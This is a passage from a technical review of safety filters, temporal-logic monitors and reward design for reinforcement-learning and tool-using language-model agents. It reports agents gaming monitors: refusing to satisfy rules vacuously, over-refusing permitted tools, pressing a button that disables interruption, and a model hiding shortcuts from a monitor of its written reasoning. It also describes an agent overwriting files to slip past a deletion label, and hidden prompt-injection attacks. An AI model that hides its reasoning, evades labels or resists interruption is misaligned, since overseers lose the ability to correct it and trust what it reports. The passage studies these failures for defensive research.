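In the most successful approach, the researchers created situations in which robots were about to collide and trained the robots to copy the filter's responses. The filter had kept such situations out of the ordinary training data. With 16 robots in the arena, teams trained this way collided in 7% of episodes, while teams that had learned only from corrected actions collided in every episode. This approach still depends on the filter's model, since the robots also learn to copy any wrong corrections.

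Könighofer and colleagues tested penalties more directly, in a two-player version of the video game Snake. The shield estimated the risk that each move would soon lead to a collision and blocked moves whose risk exceeded a threshold. In some versions, it also gave the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked move, the same as for losing the game. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

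| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 1%, with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 50%, with penalty | 741 | 925 |

The penalty helped, but agents trained without a shield did better on their own because they had learned from real collisions. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that penalising a risky move several steps before any collision makes the danger harder to learn. The size of the penalty may also have been a problem. A move with a 2% risk of losing 100 points loses 2 points on average, but the strict shield deducted 100 for it. Each row of results seems to come from a single trained agent, so retraining could change the gaps.

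A designer can also remove the shield gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying it with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent starts receiving penalties for unsafe actions while it still has some protection.

Training with penalties and no shield keeps the agent from depending on a shield, but it allows accidents during training and doesn't guarantee safety afterwards. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) tested penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 per violation. Larger penalties made the agents safer, but none guaranteed safety.

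### Keeping the monitor

The agent's dependence on the monitor does no harm as long as the monitor stays on and works. In Snake, all four kinds of agent won between 906 and 925 games with the shield on, so the differences in training hardly mattered.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the best safe policy without any penalty if the safety filter prevents every violation, restricts the agent as little as possible, and is the same in training and in use. To the agent, the filter is part of the environment, and a blocked action is an action with a different result.

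Two methods from 2026 follow this approach. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward, so the agent doesn't have to trade safety against performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots that compete against each other, each with its own filter. An unnecessary correction can give the opponent an advantage, so the robots have a reason to avoid corrections even without a penalty.

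## Experiments on tool-using language model agents

A language model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that search a database, read a file or send money. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, a program runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model before it chooses its next call. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, record each call as a tuple

c = (name, arguments, result, position)

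and the sequence of these tuples is the trace. Labelling is often easier here than for a robot, because every call already has a name and structured arguments.

Two runs can give the same answer after different tool calls. Suppose a user asks which file in a code library defines a function. One agent searches the library, opens the file and reports its path, while another gives the same path from memory. A check of the final answer passes both, although the second agent would give the wrong path if someone had moved the function.

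A customer service agent can reach the right outcome and still break a rule along the way. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose agent must confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. In one test, a customer quoted an order number and the agent disclosed the order's details without first confirming the customer's identity, so an impostor with the same number would have received them too.

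Agents often break procedural rules in runs that pass, though many of these breaches are minor. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, checked recorded runs from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that scores a run by the final state of a database. Claude 3.7 broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn in 97–99% of the runs it passed. A reward for following procedure therefore depends heavily on which rules it includes and how much weight each one has.

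### Rules about data the agent finds

An ordinary LTLf formula can require a search before an answer. It can't require the agent to process every number the search returns, because nobody knows those numbers when writing the formula. AgentLTL adds quantifiers for this purpose:

∀x ∈ D: CalledWith(tool_b, {i: x})

Here D is a function that extracts a list of values from the trace. If an earlier call returned 8, 2 and 46, the program makes three copies of the formula, one for each number, and requires all three to hold.

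Another of Elkoussy and Perez's rules requires every file, function or other identifier in the final answer to appear in something the agent has read. A refusal satisfies this rule because it contains no identifiers, and a "for all" rule is automatically true when there is nothing to check. When a stricter prompt told the models to answer only from files they had opened, 91.7% of the answers by Qwen3.5-397B that satisfied the rule were refusals. An agent rewarded only for satisfying this rule would learn to refuse.

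The temporal operators don't work as intended in the printed algorithm. For example, □(search → ◇cite) should mean that a citation follows every search. But the algorithm checks a basic fact such as "the agent called cite" against the whole trace, whichever step the formula has reached, so a run that cites first and then searches satisfies the formula. To enforce order, a designer needs a separate predicate such as Before(search, cite), which compares the first call to each tool. The constraints in the training experiment use predicates of this kind, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

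### The compliance score

A procedure in AgentLTL is a set of constraints, each with a positive weight. The compliance score is the weighted share that the trace satisfies:

C = 1 − (total weight of violated constraints) / (total weight of all constraints)

With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a run that violates only the second constraint scores 1 − 2/6 = 0.67.

For their benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez arrange the constraints in six layers:

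| Layer | What each constraint checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent takes the right branch and avoids the forbidden one | 2 |
| 2 | Arguments match values given in the prompt | 1.5 |
| 3 | All the tools appear in the right overall order | 4 |
| 4 | One particular call comes before another | 3 |
| 5 | The agent calls a tool the right number of times | 3 |
| 6 | Arguments are exactly right, including computed ones | 1 |

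The last layer has a low weight because one wrong result can spoil the arguments of every later call.

The constraints overlap, so a single mistake can count several times. One published example has six constraints with a total weight of 17. If the agent does everything right but leaves out the final call to tool_d, it violates three of them: the requirements to call tool_d (weight 2), to call tool_a before tool_d (3) and to call tool_b before tool_d (4). Its score falls to 1 − 9/17 = 0.47.

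For each task, a program carries out the procedure correctly, records its calls as a reference trace and derives these constraints from that trace. An agent can therefore lose points for a harmless difference from the reference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tested without extra training, answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly but satisfied only 15.3% of the constraints on overall order. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models take shortcuts, such as making several calls at once instead of one after another. This can be harmless when the calls don't depend on each other.

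### Training a small model on the score

Elkoussy and Perez used the score to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 examples. Each prompt describes a short procedure with generically named tools that do integer arithmetic, for example calling tool_a and then choosing between tool_b and tool_c according to the result. The tasks need three to eight calls. The training method was GRPO, with 16 runs for each prompt. The reward for a run was

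R = 0.5 C + 0.25 A + 0.25 e^(−d)

C is the compliance score. A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong number in the right format and 0 otherwise. The distance d measures how far the calls are from the reference trace. A missing call, an extra call or a wrong tool adds 1 to d, and the right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5. A run with one wrong argument and one extra call has d = 1.5, so e^(−d) is about 0.22.

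| Test set | Tasks | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns, new numbers | 83 | 4.8% | 67.5% | 0.564 | 0.850 |
| Trained patterns, some with extra calls | 100 | 12.0% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 0.769 |
| Held-out patterns | 39 | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Trained patterns, new tool names | 39 | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
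| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

On the held-out patterns, accuracy rose by 38.5 percentage points, from 3 correct answers to 18, and compliance rose by 17.5 points. The two patterns are a loop that stops at a target and a series of branching decisions. The training patterns also contain loops and branches, so this mostly tests whether the model can recombine familiar parts. The gain with new tool names shows that the model had learned more than a fixed set of names.

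A harder test used graph-exploration tasks that need two tools absent from the training data. Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 46.7%, but the 30 runs cover only ten distinct tasks, all from one template.

On the full benchmark, the base model averaged 50.5 calls per run and the trained model 9.1, so part of the improvement there may come from learning when to stop. This doesn't explain the gains on the four smaller test sets, where the average number of calls hardly changed.

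Training also made the model much worse at one pattern, a small nested loop. It went from 6 correct answers out of 7 to 1, and its compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. Elkoussy and Perez say the base model's success meant little because its traces were short and never carried out the loop. But traces without the loop's calls would fail many of the constraints on order, counts and arguments, so their compliance could hardly average 0.956. It seems more likely that training damaged a skill the model already had.

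### How much the reference trace contributes

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the formal constraints, because Elkoussy and Perez never trained a model with one of the three reward terms left out. The reference trace affects the reward twice, through the constraints derived from it and through the distance d. The program that produces the trace also produces the correct answer.

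During training, average scores on the evaluation tasks rose from 0.511 to 0.770 for compliance, from 0.296 to 0.728 for the answer term, and from 0.301 to 0.782 for the distance term. Multiplied by their weights, these increases add 0.13, 0.11 and 0.12 to the reward. Compliance has half the weight but accounts for little more than a third of the increase. Its effect on learning may differ from this share, because GRPO learns from the differences between runs of the same prompt, and a term that varies more between runs can have more influence than its weight suggests.

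Elkoussy and Perez argue that the model cannot be gaming the compliance score, because all three terms rose together. However, the other two terms were also part of the reward, so their rise is little evidence of what would happen if compliance were the only goal.

A useful control would be to train the same model on the answer and distance terms alone. Another would be to train it to imitate the reference traces directly, which uses the same information without formulas. Formal constraints should be more valuable for tasks that have many acceptable runs and no single reference. For such tasks, experts would have to write the constraints, and Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that they did not study how mistakes in those constraints would affect training.

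### Judging a run before it ends

Elkoussy and Perez call their score a dense reward, and a run can earn partial credit for satisfying some of the constraints. But the program computes the score only once, on the finished trace, so it does not give separate feedback on each step. If an agent opens an order too early on its second call and then makes eight good calls, the whole run gets one slightly lower score.

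Only AgentLTL's gate, which can block tool calls, checks unfinished runs. It adds the proposed call to the trace so far and blocks the call if that would make a constraint permanently false. It leaves rules such as "eventually call cite" for the final score.

The gate's interventions don't match this description. Across seven models, constraints on the overall order of calls caused 62,811 interventions, and constraints on arguments given in the prompt caused 61,111. Under the paper's definitions, neither kind of constraint can become permanently false during a run, because the agent could still make the right calls later. A single premature call can make a constraint on a pair of calls permanently false, yet these constraints caused no interventions. The gate in the experiment must therefore have used a stricter test than the one in the paper.

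This may explain why blocking often lowered accuracy. When the gate blocked calls but allowed them if the agent repeated them, compliance rose for five of the seven models, but accuracy fell for five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy dropped from 94.4% to 71.1%.

A designer could also use unfinished traces to give a reward at each step. Let C_t be the compliance score after t calls, calculated as if the run ended there. The reward for call t is then

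r_t = C_t − C_(t−1)

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final score minus C₀, the score of an empty trace. C₀ is the same for every run of a given task, so ranking runs by total reward gives the same order as ranking them by final score. With discounting, the designer can keep the final score as the reward and add potential-based shaping.

Suppose an agent handling a refund has three rules:

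- Check the customer's identity before opening an order (weight 3).
- Send a receipt at some point (weight 2).
- After issuing a refund, record it in the log (weight 1).

| Call | Score so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.67 | |
| check identity | 0.67 | 0 |
| open order | 0.67 | 0 |
| issue refund | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| record refund | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| send receipt | 1.00 | +0.33 |

The first rule works well as a source of penalties. An agent that opened the order before checking the customer's identity would lose 0.50 at that call. The rule gives no reward for the identity check, because the rule already holds at the start.

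The third rule is misleading. The agent loses reward for issuing the refund, which is what the customer asked for, and gets it back only when it records the refund. Early in training, an agent that hasn't learned to make the log entry receives only the penalty. The agent can also skip the refund and still score 1.00, so the task's outcome needs its own reward.

Other constraints also reward or penalise the wrong call. A rule that requires exactly three calls to a tool gives no reward for the first two. AgentLTL's rule on overall order gives its whole weight to the last call in the sequence. The rule "process every number the search returns" is true before the search and false as soon as the numbers arrive, so the agent loses reward for searching.

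One solution is to penalise a call only when it makes a rule permanently false, and to wait until the end of the run before scoring temporary verdicts. Xiao and colleagues treat unfinished duties this way when they supervise agents. If a refund still needs a confirmation, their monitor keeps the rule open and sends the agent a reminder when the agent tries to end the session.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts more information from an unfinished run. Its program treats the rules as a game between the agent and the tools, whose results the agent can't control. It marks a call as unsafe if the call would make a violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it helps to complete an outstanding duty. For a business trip, for example, the agent has to check the distance before it books anything, and the program can recommend that check. Rewarding progressing calls could credit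 the agent for preparation that the prefix score ignores, provided the agent couldn't collect the reward repeatedly. *MENTOR* uses the marks to block calls and advise agents, and its tests did not use the marks for training.

### False alarms become false penalties

Rules that suit any agent would save designers from writing constraints for each task. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other text that the agent reads. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out or changing a setting.

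On runs by GPT-4o, the monitor fired in 70.1% of successful attacks and in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). If it supplied rewards, the firings on harmless runs would be false penalties. If 5% of training runs contained a successful attack, then in 1,000 runs the monitor would penalise about 35 of the 50 attacked runs and 278 of the 950 harmless ones, so 89% of its penalties would be false. The actual rate could change during training as the agent's behaviour changed.

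The agent couldn't avoid these penalties by behaving better, because in AgentDojo the user writes a single message at the start and cannot approve anything later. The rule "get approval before a payment" therefore forbids all payments. In the banking tasks, the monitor fired in 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues contrast this with τ-bench, where users reply during the task and 52.5% of runs contain an explicit approval before the agent changes anything.

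More specific rules reduce false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues changed the payment rule so that it fired only if the recipient was missing from the account's earlier records. The revised rule raised alarms in 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, down from 11, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

Rules written for a particular procedure can do much better. Xiao and colleagues built their rules from the published procedures in SOPBench, another customer-service benchmark, and replayed runs by 23 models. The rules raised false alarms in under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models and in at most 4.5% for the rest. SOPBench evaluates agents against the same procedures, which probably helped.

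### Learning from blocked calls

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, tested what a model learns from a monitor's denials of individual calls. The monitor was a gate with rules derived from a short security policy. One rule, for example, barred the agent from paying a recipient who appeared in neither the user's messages nor the account's records. Qwen3-8B attempted AgentDojo tasks under attack, and Yu paired its runs on the same task. In each pair, the preferred run completed the task without any call that the gate would deny. The rejected run contained such a call, and Yu cut the run off after the turn with that call.

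Yu then used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred run and less likely to produce the rejected one. Yu therefore used the gate's verdict to select training examples rather than as a numerical reward. Yu also defined such a reward, 1 for success minus a penalty for each denied call, but did not train on it directly.

The table shows how the models did on new tasks with the gate switched off. All the preference-trained models learned from the same preferred runs.

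| Training | Runs with a forbidden call | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Copying compliant successes only | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Rejecting failures without a forbidden call | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Rejecting any failures | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Rejecting successful attacks | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Rejecting forbidden calls | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

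The gate's verdicts clearly affected what the model learned, since rejecting ordinary failures did little to reduce forbidden calls. To test whether the position of the verdicts in the run also mattered, Yu trained another model on the same rejected runs but cut them at random turns. It made forbidden calls in 16.9% of runs, compared with 9.2% for a model trained on runs cut at the denied call. This is a fairly direct test of feedback about a particular step, but each figure comes from one training run. On the tasks that all the models completed without technical errors, the gap was 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0 to 17.3.

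Part of the improvement came from the agent avoiding useful tools. Permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. On travel tasks that required the agent to change something, the completion rate fell from 64.3% to zero because the agent stopped creating calendar events.

False denials contributed to this. In 26 of the 71 successful training runs where the gate flagged a call, it flagged the action the user had requested, so those runs could not serve as preferred examples. The compliant training runs contained no legitimate use of the main payment tool, so the model had no examples from which to learn the difference between forbidden and permitted payments. Yu recommends first running the gate on the untrained model's runs to find legitimate actions it would deny. Yu's own check found several, but the training used the rules unchanged.

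The test results understate the damage because the gate that selected the training examples also counted the forbidden calls, so an agent that never uses a guarded tool gets a perfect result on that measure. In a separate airline test, the trained agent made no bookings, cancellations or other changes in 60 simulated conversations, yet passed 31.7% of them.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the inaction trap and warn that using a penalty alone causes it. They combine a reward for the outcome with penalties for breaking rules along the way, such as skipping authentication. Agents trained this way completed most tasks with almost no violations, whereas agents rewarded only for the outcome broke a rule in nearly every episode. Adding a reward for progress helped only on tasks where the agent could partly succeed. Yu describes Li and Shi's penalties as hand-written, so their results support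 penalising individual steps but aren't evidence that deriving the penalties from a formula helps.

*PROBE* (2026) describes an auditor, a model that converses with a tool-using agent and tries to expose violations of the agent's policy. The auditor gets a reward after every turn, based partly on automatic policy checks. The reward favours new kinds of violation over repeats, because otherwise the auditor could keep collecting it by provoking the same violation. The program must therefore count how often each policy check has fired.

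## Audits of trained agents, specifications and labels

Suppose an office robot must answer every request it receives, written □(request → ◇answer), and the monitor finds no violation in 1,000 test episodes. By the earlier calculation, the violation rate is then below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if only ten episodes contained a request, the robot might still fail in as many as 26% of episodes with requests, because a robot with that failure rate would pass all ten about 5% of the time. If none did, the test gives no information about how the robot would respond to a request.

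A run satisfies a formula vacuously when part of the formula makes no difference to the verdict. Training can encourage this. For example, a robot rewarded only for satisfying □(request → ◇answer) can collect the full reward by avoiding anyone who might make a request.

### Testing whether a clause mattered

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, by Lorenzo Bacchiani, turns this idea into an audit of trained agents. Its main example is a version of Frozen Lake with two extra cells, "act" and "reset". The formula is

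◇goal ∧ □¬hole ∧ □(act → ◇reset)

The last clause requires an agent that visits the act cell to visit the reset cell then or later. Two safe routes reach the goal in eight moves. One goes through act and then reset, and the other avoids act. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward.

To tell them apart, the audit replaces "reset" with "false", as if resetting were impossible. The last clause then becomes □¬act. The route that avoids act still satisfies the altered formula, so the reset requirement made no difference to it. The route through act now fails, so it had relied on the reset. An agent's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs in which the clause made no difference:

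V = 1 − P(altered formula fails | original formula holds)

A high score may be due to the environment alone, so Bacchiani also calculates the lowest score that any policy could have while reliably satisfying the formula. Another measure compares each agent with other trained agents that have nearly the same success rate and task reward.

Bacchiani trained agents by tabular Q-learning with three rewards: the environment's task reward, a sparse reward for satisfying the formula by the end of the episode, and that sparse reward plus potential-based shaping. Frozen Lake had 50 agents for each reward. On average, agents with the sparse reward had vacuity scores 0.237 higher than comparable agents (95% confidence interval 0.145 to 0.325), and those with shaping scored 0.165 lower (0.060 to 0.270). The lowest possible score was 0. For the task reward, the interval included zero. The sparse and shaped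 rewards have the same best policies, so the difference comes from which of those policies the agents learned.

The other environments gave varied results:

| Environment | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | After a maintenance warning, return to a set location | No trained agent triggered the warning |
| Office, with decorations | Don't step on a decoration | All agents took a route that avoided decorations at no cost |
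| Office, two errands | Collect coffee and mail in either order | Each order went unused in about half the runs, whatever the reward |
| Water tank | After switching mode, stay in the new mode for a while | Agents rewarded for the formula nearly always satisfied it, and the clause mattered |
| 9 × 9 colour grid | Visit all the colours and avoid hazards | Shaping succeeded in 28 of 28 runs, the other rewards in none |
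| 15 × 9 colour grid | The same, with a moving enemy | Shaping succeeded in 11 of 11 runs, the other rewards in none |
| Absent Supervisor | Obey a rule even when the supervisor is away | With shaping, agents always succeeded; with the other rewards, half the time |
| Safe Interruptibility | Don't press the button that disables interruption | 47 of 50 agents with the task reward pressed it; none of the other 100 did |
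| Whisky and Gold | Reach the gold without taking whisky, which makes later actions unreliable | 27 of 50 agents with the task reward succeeded reliably, as did all the others |

Bacchiani classes Taxi as a case where the environment determines the role of the clause. The evidence is that all 15 agents avoided the warning, which could also happen if triggering it were possible but pointless. Either way, the runs don't show what these agents would do after a warning.

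In the colour grids, the sparse reward failed even after two million episodes, although it used the same formula as the shaped reward. The shaped reward succeeded because it included intermediate rewards. Bacchiani derived these from the formula, but a hand-written potential might have worked too.

For cases like Frozen Lake, Bacchiani recommends running tests that force the trigger condition and preferring agents that exercise the clause. The tests are useful for any conditional rule, but the preference is more doubtful. If the rule is "report any damage you cause", the best agent causes no damage, so it satisfies the rule vacuously and the preference would count against it.

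### Whether the formula shaped the policy

To find out whether a clause influenced training, a researcher might remove it, train new agents and compare the two groups. Bacchiani proves that this test can mislead. A policy that always satisfies the stronger formula also always satisfies the weaker one, so it earns the maximum reward under both. On Frozen Lake, a policy that goes through act and then reset is optimal with or without the reset clause. The two groups may therefore behave alike even if the clause can affect training, and a difference between them may only show that they settled on different policies of equal value.

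The theorem casts more doubt on a negative result than on a positive one. If two large groups differ consistently across random seeds, the changed reward must have affected learning, even if both groups' policies are optimal. Bacchiani's comparison of sparse and shaped rewards uses the same reasoning.

Many published formulas are also hard to test this way. Bacchiani examined 173 specifications, 149 from DeepLTL, a system that trains agents on temporal logic tasks, and the rest from work on reward machines. Of the 4,526 parts that a researcher could try to weaken, only 631 (14%) passed the audit's syntactic checks. The most common problem, affecting 3,482 parts, was that weakening one part gave the same formula as weakening another, so retraining could not show which of them mattered.

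As a control, Bacchiani trained 50 agents to reach the goal through the act cell and 50 to reach it without entering that cell. Every agent learned its own objective. A statistical distance between the places the two groups visited was 0.618, above the threshold of 0.026 for differences due to random seeds. The measure can therefore detect an effect of training. But agents trained on opposite objectives would almost inevitably take different routes, and the control doesn't show whether the reset clause influenced the original agents.

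Agents trained on the task reward alone indicate more directly how much each formula contributed. On Frozen Lake, 49 of the 50 satisfied the whole formula although it didn't affect their reward, so agents didn't need the formula to learn acceptable behaviour. In Safe Interruptibility only 3 of 50 avoided the button, and in the colour grids none succeeded.

All these environments are small enough for exact calculation. In a larger one, an auditor can still estimate the vacuity score from recorded runs by checking each trace against both the original and the altered formula. The lowest possible score is harder to find, because it depends on every policy the agent could have learned.

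### Repairing a specification when learning fails

A correct formula can also give an agent too little guidance. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, a program that looks for the cause and rewrites the specification. It divides a task into stages, each of which requires the agent to reach one region while staying inside a safe one. If the agent's success rate on a stage is too low, AutoSpec samples some runs and tries four repairs in order:

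1. Shrink the target to the part that successful runs reached, and exclude places where runs became unsafe.
2. Add a waypoint near the middle of successful runs.
3. Keep only the part of the stage's starting region from which runs tend to succeed.
4. Add a route through another region that the specification already mentions.

In one test, the target region included a blocked room that the agent could enter but not leave. The first repair removed that room from the target, and the success rate rose from 15% to 85%. In randomly generated 100-room worlds, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to 60%, while the average running time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds.

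Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the repaired specification also satisfies the original. AutoSpec therefore can't make a task easier by dropping a requirement, and it can't correct an original that requires the wrong behavior. The guarantee is weak by itself, because even a specification that no run could satisfy would meet it, so the measured success rates matter as well.

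Some of those rates are hard to interpret. In the test of the third repair, success rose from 40% to 80%, but the starting region had included places from which the agent could not reach the goal. If the agent can choose where to enter a region, it learns to enter at a better place. If episodes begin at random places in the region, the rate may have risen only because the program stopped counting starts from which the agent could not succeed.

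AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn from. With one learning algorithm, which spread its exploration over all the stages at once, the agent never completed several of the later stages, and AutoSpec could not repair them.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that language models draft and revise specifications. If a warehouse robot found a corridor blocked, for example, a language model would suggest a new specification and write a small program to model the changed warehouse. A verifier would check the program against the specification and return any counterexample, and the language model would revise its work.

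Delgrange's proposal includes no experiments, so it gives no figures for how often the draft specifications would be wrong. The verifier can detect that a program violates a specification, but not that the specification differs from what the warehouse's owner wants. Delgrange also suggests using the verifier's results as a reward for training the language model. If the same model writes both the specification and the program, it could earn that reward by writing specifications so weak that any program passes. A vacuity test would catch some of these specifications.

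### How false labels add up

Even with the right formula, a monitor can judge only the labels it receives. Suppose the labelling function wrongly reports "goal reached" on 2% of steps, independently each time, and the agent never goes near the goal in a 50-step episode. The chance of at least one false report is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The monitor for ◇goal would therefore report success in about 64% of these episodes, since one false report makes the verdict permanently true. For 200-step episodes, the figure is 98%. Keeping it to 1% over 50 steps would require an error rate of about 0.02% per step.

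Such errors can change which policy is best. If success earns a reward of 1 at the end of the episode, an agent that stands still averages 0.64. Suppose the only route to the goal begins with a jump that ends the episode in failure half the time. An agent that jumps averages about 0.5, so it would earn more by standing still, even though it would then never reach the goal.

Labelling errors do more damage under some formulas than others. Suppose the goal and cliff labels each have a 2% false-positive rate. ◇(goal ∧ last), which requires the agent to be at the goal at the final step, depends on a single goal label, so a false success would occur in only 2% of episodes. □¬cliff requires the agent to avoid the cliff at every step, so a single false cliff label is enough to trigger a violation, and the monitor would report one in 64% of safe 50-step episodes.

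The calculation assumes independent errors, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, point out that a model's errors on repeated queries tend to be correlated. An image classifier that mistakes a doorway for the goal will probably make the same mistake at the next step. If the 2% comes from a few places the classifier always gets wrong, an agent that wanders elsewhere may never trigger a false report. But an agent in training can find one of those places and return to it in every episode, which raises the rate of false successes to nearly 100%. Measuring the labelling function's accuracy before training would not reveal this, because training changes which places the agent visits.

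### Learning with uncertain labels

One response is to give the agent probabilities instead of definite labels. In an example by Li and colleagues, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite. In one cell that contains pyrite, it estimates a 60% chance of gold. If the program treats anything above 50% as gold, the monitor state is wrong from that dig onwards, and the robot heads for the depot with pyrite.

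Keeping the probability doesn't solve the problem if the program treats every dig as independent. Suppose the robot digs ten times in a cell with an estimated 30% chance of containing gold. The program would calculate a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97% chance that the robot has found some, but the cell's contents never changed, so the chance is still 30%. Li and colleagues instead train a model that estimates the monitor state directly from the whole history.

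Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, show how misleading a sensor's accuracy can be when the event is rare. Their office grid has 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor detects 99% of real coffee machines and gives a false alarm in 1% of other cells. If every cell is equally likely, the chance that a detection is correct is

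(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65

By the same calculation, a detection of the single office cell is correct only 48% of the time. A low base rate also caused most of the false penalties in the AgentDojo example. The base rate rises as an agent learns to go to the coffee machine, so a probability calculated before training goes out of date.

Parac and colleagues use these probabilities to learn the reward machine itself. Their program generates several possible versions of each run by sampling each label according to its probability. It then searches for a small machine that fits most of these versions, and learns a new one when the agent produces a run that probably conflicts with the current machine. Agents trained this way performed about as well as agents with hand-written reward machines, and better than agents that used a neural network with its own memory.

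Both methods depend on accurate information about the outcome. Li and colleagues assume that the true rewards are available during training, so only the agent's estimate of the monitor state is uncertain. Parac and colleagues assume that the program always has correct information about when an episode ends and whether the agent succeeded. Neither method addresses a monitor that gives reward based on a false label.

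*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* presents a method that does not need to be given labels. One neural network turns each image or position into probabilities over a set of symbols, and a table of learned numbers determines how the symbols change the reward machine's state. The method trains both parts to predict the rewards the agent has received. In navigation tasks with five training runs each, the resulting agents generally did better than agents with recurrent networks. The experiments supplied the correct number of symbols, which a designer often would not know.

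The paper describes the learned machine as far more explainable than a recurrent network because it is small. But its symbols have no names, so symbol 3 might mean "at the door" or some mixture of places that happens to predict the reward. The experiments did not test whether people could interpret the symbols. The training rewards must also be supplied, and if they are wrong, the learned labels will reproduce the mistake.

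### Learning to avoid detection

Training against a detector can also make an agent harder to monitor. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized a model for taking shortcuts, meaning scoring well without properly doing the task. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

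Over the course of training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent, while language about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

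In a similar run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, though the comparison involves only two runs.

The model could avoid Google's penalty, which was not a formal monitor, by changing what it wrote while behaving the same way. A monitor that checks actions is harder to evade like this. If the property is "never step on the cliff" and the labels come from the simulator's record of the agent's position, the agent can avoid the penalty only by staying off the cliff.

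Labels for a tool-using agent are rarely so complete. Suppose a rule forbids deleting files, but the labelling function recognises only calls to a tool named `delete_file`. An agent that overwrites a file with blank text destroys the same data without a penalty. If overwriting helps the agent finish the task, training will reinforce it. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, because the reward favours harmful actions that the labels miss over those they catch.

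A designer can check whether an agent is exploiting its labelling function by keeping a second function out of training and comparing the outputs of the two. A growing gap would suggest that the agent is learning to exploit the function used in training. Google examined solutions as well as reasoning, so it could detect shortcuts that did not appear in the reasoning. Yu's experiment with blocked tool calls had no such independent check on forbidden calls.

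### What a readable property makes possible

Supporters of monitors reply that designers can at least find and fix such faults. Delgrange argues that rewards derived from logical specifications are clear and verifiable. A designer can read the formula and change one clause without touching the others. The designer can also check the formula before training, as Mallozzi and colleagues did for their racing car. The vacuity test also needs a formula, because it works by replacing one named part, such as "reset", and a neural network that outputs a reward has no such part.

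The advantage over ordinary reward code is smaller, and people can still miss readable faults, as they did in the published Taxi and racing-car specifications.

A monitor is most useful to an auditor after a suspicious result. If an agent earns a high reward for ◇goal, the auditor can replay the trace and find the step at which the verdict became permanently true, say step 17, and the label that caused it. The auditor can then compare that label with the agent's recorded position. If the agent was nowhere near the goal, the fault is in the labelling function, not the formula. With an opaque reward model, the auditor would see only a high number at step 17 and have to guess why. The comparison does need a record of what really happened, and if the only evidence is the camera image that misled the labelling function, someone has to look at the image.
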